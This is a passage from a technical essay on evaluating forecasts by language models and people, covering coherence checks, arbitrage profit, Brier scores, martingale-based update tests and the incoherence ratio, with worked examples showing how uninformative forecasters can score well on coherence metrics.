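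Ranking forecasters by coherence can even put the less informed one first. Suppose the informed forecaster overstates the probability of every negation by 0.05, for example giving 0.7 to a claim and 0.35 to its negation. The bettor can then guarantee a profit of 0.025 per unit staked against it, but none against the base-rate forecaster. Yet the informed forecaster's Brier score is 0.15 on the claims and 0.1525 on the negations, against 0.24 for the base-rate forecaster on both.

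### Whether coherence takes a world model

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that a constant 50% passes some of their checks, but they expect "being consistent under a variety of checks" to be "difficult without a consistent world model". This does not hold for every possible forecaster, since the equal-worlds forecaster passes all ten checks on unrelated events without any information about them. Their expectation can still be read as a claim about the forecasters people actually build, which can be tested.

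They tested forecasters based on eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and three sizes of Llama 3.1, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They analysed questions from forecasting sites separately from those based on news articles. All the questions had been settled, so they could compute each forecaster's Brier score and correlate it with the size of its violations on each check, using the market measure. A positive number in the table below means that forecasters with larger violations tended to have worse Brier scores. The last column repeats the constant-half forecaster's result on each check.

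| Check | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions | Constant-half |
|---|---|---|---|
| COND | 0.92 | 0.71 | fails |
| CONDCOND | 0.78 | 0.75 | fails |
| BUT | 0.20 | 0.63 | fails |
| AND | 0.68 | 0.54 | passes |
| NEGATION | 0.60 | −0.36 | passes |
| PARAPHRASE | 0.57 | 0.13 | passes |
| CONSEQUENCE | 0.51 | 0.21 | passes |
| ANDOR | 0.20 | 0.02 | passes |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 0.20 | −0.11 | passes |
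| OR | 0.14 | −0.24 | passes |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The constant-half forecaster fails COND and CONDCOND, the two checks with the highest correlations. It also fails BUT, and on the news questions these three checks have correlations of 0.63 to 0.75, while the seven it passes average 0.03. This supports the reply to some extent, because the checks that predict accuracy best are the ones that require a forecaster to fit several different numbers together. A good NEGATION score is weak evidence, since a model can get one by staying close to 0.5. That may be why the correlation for NEGATION is negative on the news questions, although with so few forecasters it may also be chance.

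One limit of these figures is that Paleka and colleagues left out every forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, such as the smallest Llama model in its basic setup. This was fair, because a forecaster that is both very inconsistent and very inaccurate would have raised the correlations and made their case look stronger. But an evaluator whose questions won't be settled until 2028 doesn't have the outcomes needed to remove forecasters that do worse than a constant 0.5, and the correlations describe only forecasters that do at least that well.

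The other limitation is that better models tend to do better at everything, including forecasting and arithmetic with probabilities. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of the correlation. They found that a model's error rate on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, correlated with its Brier score at 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks together. Their frequentist measure of violation had higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. So a coherence score may be more informative than an exam result, but how much more depends on which measure of violation is used.

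### Coherence and accuracy in newer models

These models are now two years old. Andrews and Sarkar included several from 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and found a stronger relationship. Across their 15 models, the rankings by arbitrage profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.914, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so a model's two ranks typically differed by a little under two places. Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157, while arbitrage profits varied by a factor of about a hundred. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between two models excluded zero for 101 of the 105 pairs on profit, but for only 32 on Brier score.

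The counts show that models differ measurably in coherence, but not that the 69 additional pairs differ in accuracy, or that the more coherent model in each pair is also the more accurate one. They therefore don't establish that coherence is the more sensitive measure of differences in forecasting ability.

Part of the relationship between coherence and accuracy is arithmetic. Moving an incoherent set of answers to the nearest coherent one, as measured by squared distance, lowers its total squared error by at least that squared distance in every world. Making the set coherent also requires changing at least one answer by at least the arbitrage profit. Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, had an average arbitrage profit of 0.1994, so its squared distance from coherence was at least about 0.04 on average. Dividing by the 14 questions gives at least 0.0028 of Brier score due to incoherence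 alone, about a seventh of the gap between the best and worst models. For GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model with a profit of 0.0021, this guaranteed loss is practically zero. Large violations therefore show that a model is somewhat inaccurate, but small ones show almost no inaccuracy, and a model with no violations can still be inaccurate.

Memorization could also strengthen the correlation, since a model that had memorized the returns would be both accurate and coherent. Several of the 15 models have knowledge cutoffs later than the trading days, and Andrews and Sarkar warn that this may have affected the models' accuracy scores.

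The company FutureSearch builds and evaluates forecasting agents, which are language models that search for information before answering. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* (2026) compares nine of them on 1,430 yes-or-no questions. The questions had already been settled, but each agent searched a copy of the web saved before the outcome. FutureSearch argues that the best current agents rarely violate the laws of probability outright, so it looks for a subtler inconsistency. Suppose an agent gives 8% to Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine and 7% to Russia invading Austria. The numbers are coherent, but they imply that if Russia invades any such country, there is an implausibly high chance, about 88%, that it invades Austria.

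A language model checks each agent's forecasts for such implausible combinations and changes the numbers to remove them. An agent's inconsistency is the average size of these changes in percentage points. The agent built on Claude Opus 5 needed the least correction, 0.96 points per question, and was the most accurate. The agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed 2.04 points and was the least accurate. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. Differences in consistency were statistically significant for 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for differences in Brier score.

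The measure depends on the common sense of the model that makes the corrections. If that model forecasts well, an agent that agrees with it will need few corrections and will also tend to be accurate, whether or not its own answers fit together. The published comparison does not separate the effect of this agreement from the effect of coherence. FutureSearch also assumes that each forecast is reasonable on its own. An agent that answered 50% to everything would be inconsistent on related questions, because 50% for the wider invasion and 50% for Austria is as absurd as 8% and 7%, although FutureSearch calls such an agent "perfectly consistent and useless". An agent that quotes sensible historical frequencies, with a small chance of any invasion and a tiny one for Austria, is harder to catch. A reviewer would find little to correct in its answers, even if the agent had not read the news for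 a year.

FutureSearch's top-ranked agent, Claude Opus 5, has a training cutoff of May 2026, close to the dates of the questions. The company ran several tests for leaked knowledge and found none, but it calls this agent's result more provisional than the others.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark for forecasting by language models that includes two simple consistency checks. One covers mutually exclusive outcomes, and the other covers chains of implication, such as a bitcoin price above $220,000 implying a price above $200,000. Most of the models scored excellently on both. When nearly every model passes, such checks cannot distinguish good forecasters from bad ones, and only a more demanding set of checks will still produce a ranking.

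### People who contradict themselves less

Psychologists have also studied whether people's probability judgments tend to be more accurate when they are more coherent. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) reports that studies published between 1987 and 1994 found no consistent correlation between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues doubt that conclusion because the samples were too small and the coherence measure let opposite errors cancel. Someone whose probabilities added up to 1.1 on one topic and 0.9 on another would have looked coherent. Later studies did find correlations, for example in predictions of the winner of baseball's 2011 championship. Superforecasters, the top 2% of participants in a large tournament on geopolitical questions, also did better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence.

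If coherent people know more, a group forecast should improve when it gives them more weight. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues developed this idea in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), and Collins and colleagues reanalysed their data. Fifty-eight psychology students had judged the probability of four related statements on each of 60 topics. On one topic, the statements were that the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong, was not Armstrong, was Buzz Aldrin, and was either Armstrong or Aldrin.

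For each student, the researchers found the nearest set of probabilities satisfying P(Armstrong) + P(Aldrin) = P(either), and measured its distance from the student's own answers. One rule for turning a distance *d* into a weight is e^(−*βd*), where a larger *β* penalizes incoherence more heavily. Suppose a student answers 0.8 for Armstrong, 0.3 for Aldrin and 0.9 for either. The first two add up to 0.2 more than the third, so the distance is 0.115, and with *β* = 10 the weight is 0.32. An equal-worlds student who has never heard of the moon landing sees three possibilities (Armstrong, Aldrin or someone else) and answers 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. These answers are perfectly coherent, so they receive a weight of 1, about three times that of the student who is fairly sure of the right answer.

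The method nevertheless improved accuracy in practice. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), Wang and colleagues applied similar weights to nearly half a million probability estimates that about 16,000 people made about the 2008 US presidential election, and the result was more accurate than an unweighted adjustment. In *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019), Fan and colleagues tested several forms of weighting in another experiment that included forecasts.

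Collins and colleagues suggest two reasons why weighting by coherence works. In some tasks, such as combining statistics by Bayes' rule, obeying the laws of probability is part of getting the right answer. In others, such as general knowledge, coherence is only a sign that someone knows the answer. That sign is useful as long as ignorant people tend to give haphazard numbers, which the equal-worlds student does not do. Weighting helped less when the question format made coherence trivial, and the most extreme weights sometimes reduced accuracy. Coherence on one task was also only a limited guide to accuracy on another, so testing a language model's coherence on stock returns gives limited evidence about the accuracy of its election forecasts.

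### Two empty forecasters on the stock panel

The design of Andrews and Sarkar's panel lets us calculate how uninformative forecasters would have ranked against their 15 models. The calculation below is not in their paper.

The equal-worlds forecaster answers 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 when a question covers one, two or three of the four bins. The return always falls in exactly one bin, so the squared errors on the single-bin questions add up to 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The six pairs add 0.25 each, or 1.5 in total. Three of the four groups of three contain the return and one does not, which adds another 0.75. The total is 3, so the Brier score over the 14 questions is 3/14, or 0.2143, for every stock on every day. That is better than the worst model's 0.2157.

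A second uninformative forecaster gives the same answers for every stock on every day, using the bell curve's probabilities of 0.159 for each outer bin and 0.341 for each inner one, or sums of them. If standardized returns are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its expected score on a question with true probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which averages about 0.205 over the 14 questions. The derivation above gives the same result, since the mean squared difference between the equal-worlds answers and these is 0.0095.

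| Forecaster | Arbitrage profit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-half | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Equal-worlds | 0 | 0.2143 |
| Normal table | 0 | about 0.205 if returns are normal |
| The 15 language models | 0.002 to 0.199 | 0.1966 to 0.2157 |

Real returns are not exactly normal. The normal table's penalty is 0.172 for a return within one standard deviation of zero and 0.276 for a return further out, so its score depends only on the share of returns further out. A normal distribution implies a share of 32%, and any share between 24% and 42% would put the table's score inside the models' range. With a share below 24%, the table would have scored better than all 15 models. Daily returns usually cluster more tightly around zero than a normal distribution with the same spread, so the table may well have scored better than 0.205.

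Both uninformative forecasters would have ranked above every model on coherence. If the comparison had included the equal-worlds forecaster and it had ranked fifteenth out of sixteen on accuracy, the rank correlation between coherence and accuracy would have dropped from 0.91 to about 0.62.

The normal table does contain a world model, since someone had to learn that extreme returns are rarer than small ones, and this distinguishes outer bins from inner ones. But it gives the same answers for every company on every date, so it is a base-rate forecaster for this panel. No one can say much about the size of a stock's return tomorrow beyond its usual spread. The difference between the two empty forecasters is half as large as the whole range of the models' scores. The high correlation on this panel may therefore reflect how closely each model reproduces a bell curve, which a model could do perfectly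 without foreseeing any particular event. Knowledge can help more on the questions that Paleka and colleagues and FutureSearch used, and the correlations there are lower.

### Prompts and repairs that change coherence

Correlations across models do not show whether making one model more coherent also makes it more informative. Andrews and Sarkar varied what they told GPT-OSS-120B while keeping the questions the same. When they added a count of how many of the past 60 returns had fallen in each bin, the model's arbitrage profit fell significantly. When they instead named the company, the profit rose slightly. When they also added a news headline about the company from the same day, it rose by a large amount.

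The frequencies summarized returns that the model could already see, so they added no information. A model that copied them would be perfectly coherent but would ignore the news. The headline was new, and in principle it was the only part of any of these prompts that could distinguish this company's next day from another's. An evaluator who chose among the prompts by arbitrage profit would include the frequencies and leave out the headline.

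The experiment shows that coherence can change a great deal for reasons unrelated to knowledge, but not that information generally makes forecasts less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar do not report whether the headline made the forecasts more accurate, and it may only have distracted the model. Irrelevant remarks also raised the arbitrage profit, including a mention by the person asking that they had had coffee that morning. The model's answers also became much less coherent when it was told to start from the historical frequencies and then apply its judgment, although one might expect this instruction to push it towards a fixed table.

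Paleka and colleagues tried correcting inconsistent forecasts after the fact. Their forecaster asks a model several related questions and replaces its answers with the consistent prices a bettor would choose. The corrected answers were more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but the researchers saw no reliable improvement on other checks or in accuracy.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found that the most consistent forecasts were not the most accurate. They started from forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search on questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. They then asked for forecasts on related questions and compared several ways to reconcile the answers. A language model without special training removed every consistency violation they measured but worsened the Brier score by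 4%, from 0.152 to about 0.158. Replacing each set of answers with the nearest consistent set also removed every violation, and it improved the score by 2.8%. A model they had trained for the task left some violations in place but improved the score by 9.3%, although its advantage shrank to 2.7% when they withheld the forecaster's written reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues use an example to show why consistency alone gives little guidance on how to correct forecasts. A forecaster gives a candidate a 0.40 probability of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 probability of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent answers are 0.45 for both. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both answers improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first answer was already correct and the change makes it worse. The total squared error still falls in the second case, from 0.04 to 0.025, because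 the second answer improves by more than the first worsens. But an evaluator who scores only the first question would see the error increase.

FutureSearch's corrections improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, four of them significantly, and the less consistent agents tended to gain more. The corrections relied on the reviewing model's own judgment of which combinations were plausible. Like the written reasoning in Yuan and colleagues' method, this is information that does not come from the laws of probability. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) found that, in classification tasks, rebuilding a system's predictions from separate answers about broad categories and narrower labels made one system more accurate and another less accurate. The paper recommends reporting predictive quality and coherence separately.

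### Choosing among trained models

A poor coherence score is stronger evidence than a good one. If a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to both a claim and its negation, at least one of those probabilities is wrong by 0.2 or more, regardless of the outcome or how the developers trained the model. An evaluator can reject such a model, or at least refuse to use its answers together.

A good coherence score helps an evaluator choose between forecasters only under further assumptions about them. The correlations come from language models trained on large amounts of text, and mostly from models that already forecast better than a constant 0.5. If an evaluator has several such models that have beaten the base rate on settled questions, the more coherent one is probably the better choice when nothing else separates them. This is most plausible when the gap in coherence is large, such as the hundredfold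 difference between GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral Small 3.2. The score does little to distinguish models whose violations are all close to zero.

The evidence does not apply to choosing between a language model and a statistical table, or between two prompts for one model, because the more coherent option can be the one that uses less information. It is also weaker when the evaluator searches many candidates for the best coherence score. A search over prompts, wrappers and simple rules will eventually find something like the normal table, which no trained model in Andrews and Sarkar's study could have beaten on coherence. Paleka and colleagues warn of the same danger if developers train a model to improve its score.

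The correlation between coherence and accuracy comes from questions that were settled within weeks or months, and no one has yet measured whether it holds for questions thirty years away. FutureSearch argues that its coherence measure works as well at thirty years as at thirty days because it does not need outcomes, but this only means that evaluators can compute it at both horizons. As the horizon lengthens, there is less evidence to distinguish one question from another, and even a well-informed forecaster's answers should move towards the base rate. At thirty years, a model that has weighed all the available evidence and one that has looked up a historical frequency may give almost the same coherent answers.

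## Checking how forecasts change when evidence arrives

New evidence should change a model's forecast if the model uses evidence, but not if it only repeats a historical frequency. An evaluator can check for this change long before the question is settled. But most tests of forecast updates check only whether the changes obey the laws of probability, so a forecaster that never changes its answer passes them.

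### The martingale property

Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 0.3 chance of passing but expects to give it 0.5 next week, whatever happens in between. She already has a reason to say 0.5, so she should say it now. The martingale property requires a forecaster's expected future probability to equal her present one. The name comes from probability theory, where a martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game.

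The property follows from conditioning, the rule that on learning *e* a forecaster's new probability for A should be P(A|*e*) = P(A and *e*)/P(*e*). Weight each possible new probability by the chance of learning the evidence that leads to it:

Σ P(*e*) P(A|*e*) = Σ P(A and *e*)

= P(A).

The last step holds because exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence will turn up. In the running example, the informed forecaster forecasts 0.4 before it has read anything. After reading, it forecasts 0.7 on half of the questions and 0.1 on the other half, which average 0.4.

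The EXPEVIDENCE check uses the same equation, but it requires the forecaster to state conditional probabilities in advance, while the tests below use the changes the forecaster actually makes. The difference matters because the weights P(*e*) are the forecaster's own probabilities. A forecaster who thought good news unlikely and then receives it will raise the forecast without violating the equation. An evaluator who averages over real events therefore tests both whether the updates are coherent and whether the forecaster had the right expectations about the news.

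### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a number. They take many questions, record the probability before and after a model reasons about each one, and fit a straight line:

update = β₀ + β₁ × prior + error.

The Martingale Score is the slope β₁ from a regression of the update on the prior. Under the martingale property, the update can't be predicted from the prior, so the slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, a forecast that starts at 0.8 gains 0.06 on average relative to one that starts at 0.2.

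They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, in three domains. The models forecast events from Metaculus and Polymarket, judged opinions posted on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. In both cases, it was given no special instructions, told to be critical of its own opinion, or told to argue only for what it already believed.

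Step-by-step reasoning gave a positive slope in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instruction and domain. The slope per reasoning step averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for the Reddit opinions and 0.086 for paper decisions, so the effect can build up over a long argument. The instruction to argue one side raised GPT-4o's slope on forecasting from 0.002 to 0.090, as one would expect, but lowered it on paper decisions from 0.073 to −0.086. The slope therefore does not always increase with one-sidedness.

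The probabilities came from GPT-4o, not from the models themselves. It read each chain of reasoning and assigned a probability after every step, with instructions to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer". Its probabilities correlated with those of two human readers at 0.88 and 0.72, on about 20 problems each. If forecasters state their own probabilities, an evaluator can use those directly and avoid the question of whether the judge is reporting its own belief or the forecaster's.

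In forecasting, combinations with a slope further from zero also had worse Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, a slope of 0.04 went with a Brier score worse than 0.25, which is what a constant forecast of 0.5 gets, and the ideal slope of zero went with a score only slightly better than 0.25. He and colleagues could not show the same relationship for paper decisions, and they attribute this to noise in the decisions.

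### A score of zero for never updating

If a forecaster never changes its answers, every update is zero, so the fitted line is flat and the Martingale Score is zero, the ideal value. A forecaster could therefore assign 0.7 to some questions and 0.1 to others at random, ignore all later evidence, and score better than 51 of the 54 combinations above.

The same arithmetic favours forecasters that respond only slightly to evidence. If a forecaster shrinks each update to a tenth of its size, its slope also falls to a tenth, and the justified part of the updates shrinks along with the biased part. He and colleagues found that debate produced much smaller updates than step-by-step reasoning. None of the 18 debate results in forecasting differed significantly from zero, which could mean that debate made the models more open-minded or only that it made them update less.

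The slope is undefined for the constant-half forecaster, because fitting a line requires priors that vary and its priors are all 0.5. The proof behind the Martingale Score assumes this variation. The base-rate forecaster's slope is also undefined on the 1,000 questions, but if the evaluator adds their negations, its priors are 0.4 and 0.6 and its slope is zero.

Random variation in the answers can also hide a real bias. If a prior is too high by chance, the next answer will tend to be lower, which pushes the slope down. Suppose a model's priors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and each stated prior has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the model otherwise updates perfectly, the expected slope is −0.0016/0.0416, or about −0.038, which would be enough to cancel the average entrenchment in forecasting.

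He and colleagues supplied no outside evidence during the reasoning, and they leave adding it to later work. A model that ends its reasoning with the probability it started with may therefore have done nothing wrong, since it received no new facts. Keeping the same probability is a failure only when relevant evidence has arrived.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a test that takes the size of the changes into account. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. For a forecaster who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The reason is that for any single change from *p*₀ to *p*₁,

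(*p*₁ − *p*₀)² − [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] = (2*p*₀ − 1)(*p*₀ − *p*₁).

The left side is movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. The martingale property implies that *p*₀ − *p*₁ averages zero, so the right side does too, and movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. No uncertainty remains once a question settles, so total movement must average *p*₀(1 − *p*₀), where *p*₀ is the opening forecast.

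Their example is the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads, which starts at 1/4. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0 and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, so the movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. Each case has probability 1/2, so the average is 3/16, which is 1/4 × 3/4.

The table below applies the identity to the running example. Each forecaster gives a probability before seeing any evidence and another after reading it, then moves to 1 or 0 when the question settles. The constant-half forecaster starts at 0.5 and the others at 0.4. Two forecasters are new: the half-step forecaster, which reads the evidence correctly but moves only half as far as the informed one, and the coin-swayed forecaster, which moves to 0.7 or 0.1 depending on a coin toss.

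| Forecaster | Answer after evidence | Movement at evidence | Movement at settlement | Total | Opening uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-half | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Base-rate | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Informed | 0.7 or 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Half-step | 0.55 or 0.25 | 0.0225 | 0.1725 | 0.195 | 0.24 |
| Overconfident | 0.95 or 0.02 | 0.2235 | 0.1845 | 0.408 | 0.24 |
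| Coin-swayed | 0.7 or 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

The constant-half, base-rate and informed forecasters all pass the test, even though it includes the outcomes. For the base-rate forecaster, 40% of questions move from 0.4 to 1 and 60% move from 0.4 to 0, so the average movement is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. The constant-half forecaster passes although its forecasts are wrong on average, since only 40% of the answers are "yes". Moving from 0.5 to either 0 or 1 gives a movement of 0.25, so the frequency of "yes" doesn't affect the result. Augenblick and Rabin point out this weakness themselves. When *p*₀ is 1/2, the factor 2*p*₀ − 1 is zero, and the test would accept even a forecaster that always moved from 1/2 to 3/4.

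The half-step forecaster, which uses half of the evidence, fails the test because its total movement falls short of the opening uncertainty by 0.045. The base-rate forecaster uses none of the evidence and passes, although it is a much worse forecaster. The movement at settlement is the squared difference between the last forecast and the outcome, so its average is the Brier score of that forecast. This score is 0.1725 for the half-step forecaster and 0.24 for the base-rate forecaster.

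The informed forecaster's average uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*), drops from 0.24 to 0.15 when the evidence arrives, while that of the two uninformative forecasters does not change until the end. An evaluator can measure this drop from the stated probabilities alone, years before the questions settle. If the informed forecaster's probabilities are right given what it has read, the drop of 0.09 is also the amount by which its Brier score improves on the base rate's, as in the comparison of forecasters with more and less information.

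An early drop in uncertainty proves little if the probabilities are wrong. Until the questions settle, the coin-swayed forecaster has the same movement and the same drop in uncertainty as the informed one, even though its forecasts are worthless. The overconfident forecaster moves the most when the evidence arrives, but before settlement its movement exceeds its reduction in uncertainty by only 0.017. Most of its failure appears when the outcomes arrive.

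Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, these people's forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and those whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others. For prices on the betting exchange Betfair, movement and the fall in uncertainty were close to equal once the researchers removed rapid fluctuations. A forecaster who gave a correct base rate for each event and kept it until the outcome was known would also have matched the two quantities, and so would have looked more rational than these people.

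Lack of movement is also hard to detect statistically. A forecast that opens at 0.5 has an expected movement of 0.25 if it is updated correctly, so its total movement can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time. One series that moves that much is enough to reject correct updating, but Augenblick and Rabin note that no single series of very small movements is.

### The incoherence ratio

Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, avoid mixing incoherent updates with wrong expectations by drawing the evidence from the model itself. The model predicts the next observations, and a program draws simulated observations from that prediction. The model then updates on them and predicts the target again. After many rounds, they compare the average updated prediction with the original one. For a yes-or-no question, their incoherence ratio reduces to

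Ψ = (average updated probability − current probability)² / variance of the updated probabilities.

The numerator measures systematic drift and the denominator measures how much the updates vary with the evidence. For the informed forecaster, the drift is zero and the variance is 0.09, so the ratio is zero. Suppose the overconfident forecaster starts at 0.4 and correctly expects the evidence to be favourable half the time. Its updated answers average 0.485, a drift of 0.085, so the ratio is 0.085²/0.465², or about 0.033.

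A bettor can turn such drift into a sure profit. She sells the overconfident forecaster a ticket that pays a dollar if the answer is "no", at its present price of 60 cents. She also buys a contract worth whatever the forecaster will charge for that ticket after reading the evidence. The contract costs 51.5 cents, the price the forecaster expects to charge. When the evidence arrives, she uses the contract's payout to buy back the ticket. She keeps 8.5 cents whatever the evidence and outcome. Philosophers call this a diachronic Dutch book, a set of bets made at different times that guarantees a profit.

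Nobody can make this profit from a forecaster that never updates, because its price stays the same. Its incoherence ratio is zero divided by zero. In an appendix, Reason and colleagues call an unchanged prediction "trivially coherent" and set its ratio to 0, so that 0 always means coherence. If the prediction shifts by the same amount whatever the evidence, the variance is again zero but the drift is not, so the ratio is infinite.

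The value of 0 is a convention, because the ratio can take any value when the drift and the spread are both close to zero. A forecaster that moves from 0.4 to 0.401 or 0.399 with equal probability has a ratio of 0. One that is equally likely to move to 0.402 or stay at 0.4 has a ratio of 1. Neither has learned much. Reason and colleagues note that the numerator and denominator give the absolute sizes of the drift and the spread, and an evaluator looking for empty forecasts needs the spread more than the ratio.

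Randomness in the updates also lowers the ratio, because it increases the variance without changing the average drift. Reason and colleagues propose updating twice on each set of simulated observations, with fresh randomness each time. The variation shared by the two updates shows how much of the total comes from the evidence.

They also tested whether incoherent updating leads to bad decisions, using models that must choose which data to collect next. Two standard formulas for the value of new data always agree for a coherent model. For eight approximate models on 1,000 artificial classification problems, the formulas gave different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions. A model's ratio was a good predictor of how far apart its two formulas were, but not of the loss caused by a disagreement (rank correlation 0.01 over all disagreements). The average loss for each model had a rank correlation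 of 0.90 with the model's inaccuracy and only 0.24 with its ratio, although this comparison covers only eight models.

Two of these models, a transformer and a network trained with Bayes by backprop, had nearly identical ratios of about 0.010. But the Bayes by backprop network lost more than eight times as much from a disagreement, and its predictions were much further from the truth. Reason and colleagues conclude that measuring incoherence "cannot substitute for held-out evaluation when choosing a model". Their models were small statistical and neural models, so the result may not carry over to language models that forecast the news. But the argument is general, since a model can condition perfectly on wrong assumptions.

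### Testing with relevant and irrelevant evidence

An evaluator can catch a forecaster that never updates by reporting how much its forecasts change, as well as whether the changes are coherent. The evaluator asks each question in three separate sessions, once alone, once with relevant evidence, and once with an irrelevant text of similar length and style, such as an article meant for a different question on the list. For each kind of text, the evaluator reports the drift (the average change from the answer given without evidence) and the movement (the average squared change).

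| Forecaster | Drift, relevant | Movement, relevant | Drift, irrelevant | Movement, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-half | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base-rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Informed | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.085 | 0.2235 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-swayed | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

Drift alone would not distinguish the empty forecasters from the informed one. Movement on relevant evidence does, and movement on irrelevant evidence identifies the coin-swayed forecaster. Neither measurement requires outcomes. Real models will show some movement whatever the evidence, because their answers vary between sessions. If each answer carries an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, two sessions with identical text will produce a movement of 0.005 on average. The evaluator can measure this baseline by asking the bare question twice.

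The drift figure is meaningful only if the evaluator selects the evidence fairly. An evaluator who showed the informed forecaster evidence on the likely half alone would see its forecasts rise by 0.3 every time and might mistake this for bias. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose evidence by a fixed rule, such as all news on the topic up to a certain date, or ask about both outcomes of a future event. For example, the evaluator asks how likely a committee is to approve a bill, then how likely the bill is to pass if the committee approves it and if it doesn't. If the answers are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.3, which should match the forecast without evidence, and the movement is 0.04.

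*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) proposes comparing how much models update when the same information is presented as something they have learned and as something someone said. A forecaster may reasonably update less on hearsay, so the evaluator should introduce the relevant and irrelevant texts with the same words.

The test should also include weak evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If language models behave similarly, a test that used only strong evidence would make them look too cautious and miss their overreaction to weak evidence.

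Drift and movement don't show whether a forecaster moved in the right direction. A forecaster that misread everything, going to 0.1 on the likely half and 0.7 on the unlikely half, would have the same row in the table as the informed one. To catch it, the evaluator can label each text in advance as supporting or opposing a "yes". *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a similar test, in which models judge a scientific hypothesis with no evidence and then with up to 16 pieces of it. On average, every model moved up after supporting evidence, down after opposing evidence, and only a little after inconclusive evidence. On questions about genetic variants, however, every model gave indirect evidence too much weight compared with the experts' ranking. The labels have to come from someone who knows the subject, because models may share a misreading.

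It is harder to establish how much a forecast should move, since on most real questions nobody knows how strong the evidence is. Filbry and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing worlds of fictional proteins and giving each model the starting probabilities and the exact chances of every experimental result, so that they could calculate the correct answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. After several experiments, the probability they put on the true protein was more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal forecaster choosing its own experiments. With reasoning, the best of these models matched the ideal. A model that does well on this task can calculate an update when given the numbers, but a forecaster reading the news has to judge how much each report should count.

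## Splitting a forecast score into calibration and refinement

Once questions settle, the Brier score measures in one number how far the forecasts were from the outcomes. But this number mixes two kinds of failure. The overconfident forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones well, but scores 0.184 because its probabilities are too extreme. The base-rate forecaster scores 0.24 because it doesn't separate them at all, although the probability it gives every question is right on average. The score can be split algebraically into two terms that measure these failures separately.

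### The split for the Brier score

Put all the questions that received the same forecast *p* into one group, and let *c* be the frequency of "yes" in that group. Let *y* be 1 for a question that turned out "yes" and 0 for one that turned out "no". Write *y* − *p* as (*y* − *c*) + (*c* − *p*) and square it, as in the comparison of forecasters with more and less information. The cross term again averages zero, because within a group *c* − *p* is the same for every question and *y* − *c* averages zero. That leaves (*p* − *c*)² and (*y* − *c*)². The term (*y* − *c*)² is (1 − *c*)² for a share *c* of the questions and *c*² for the rest, which averages *c*(1 − *c*). Over all the questions, then,

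E[(*p* − *y*)²] = E[(*p* − *c*)²] + E[*c*(1 − *c*)].

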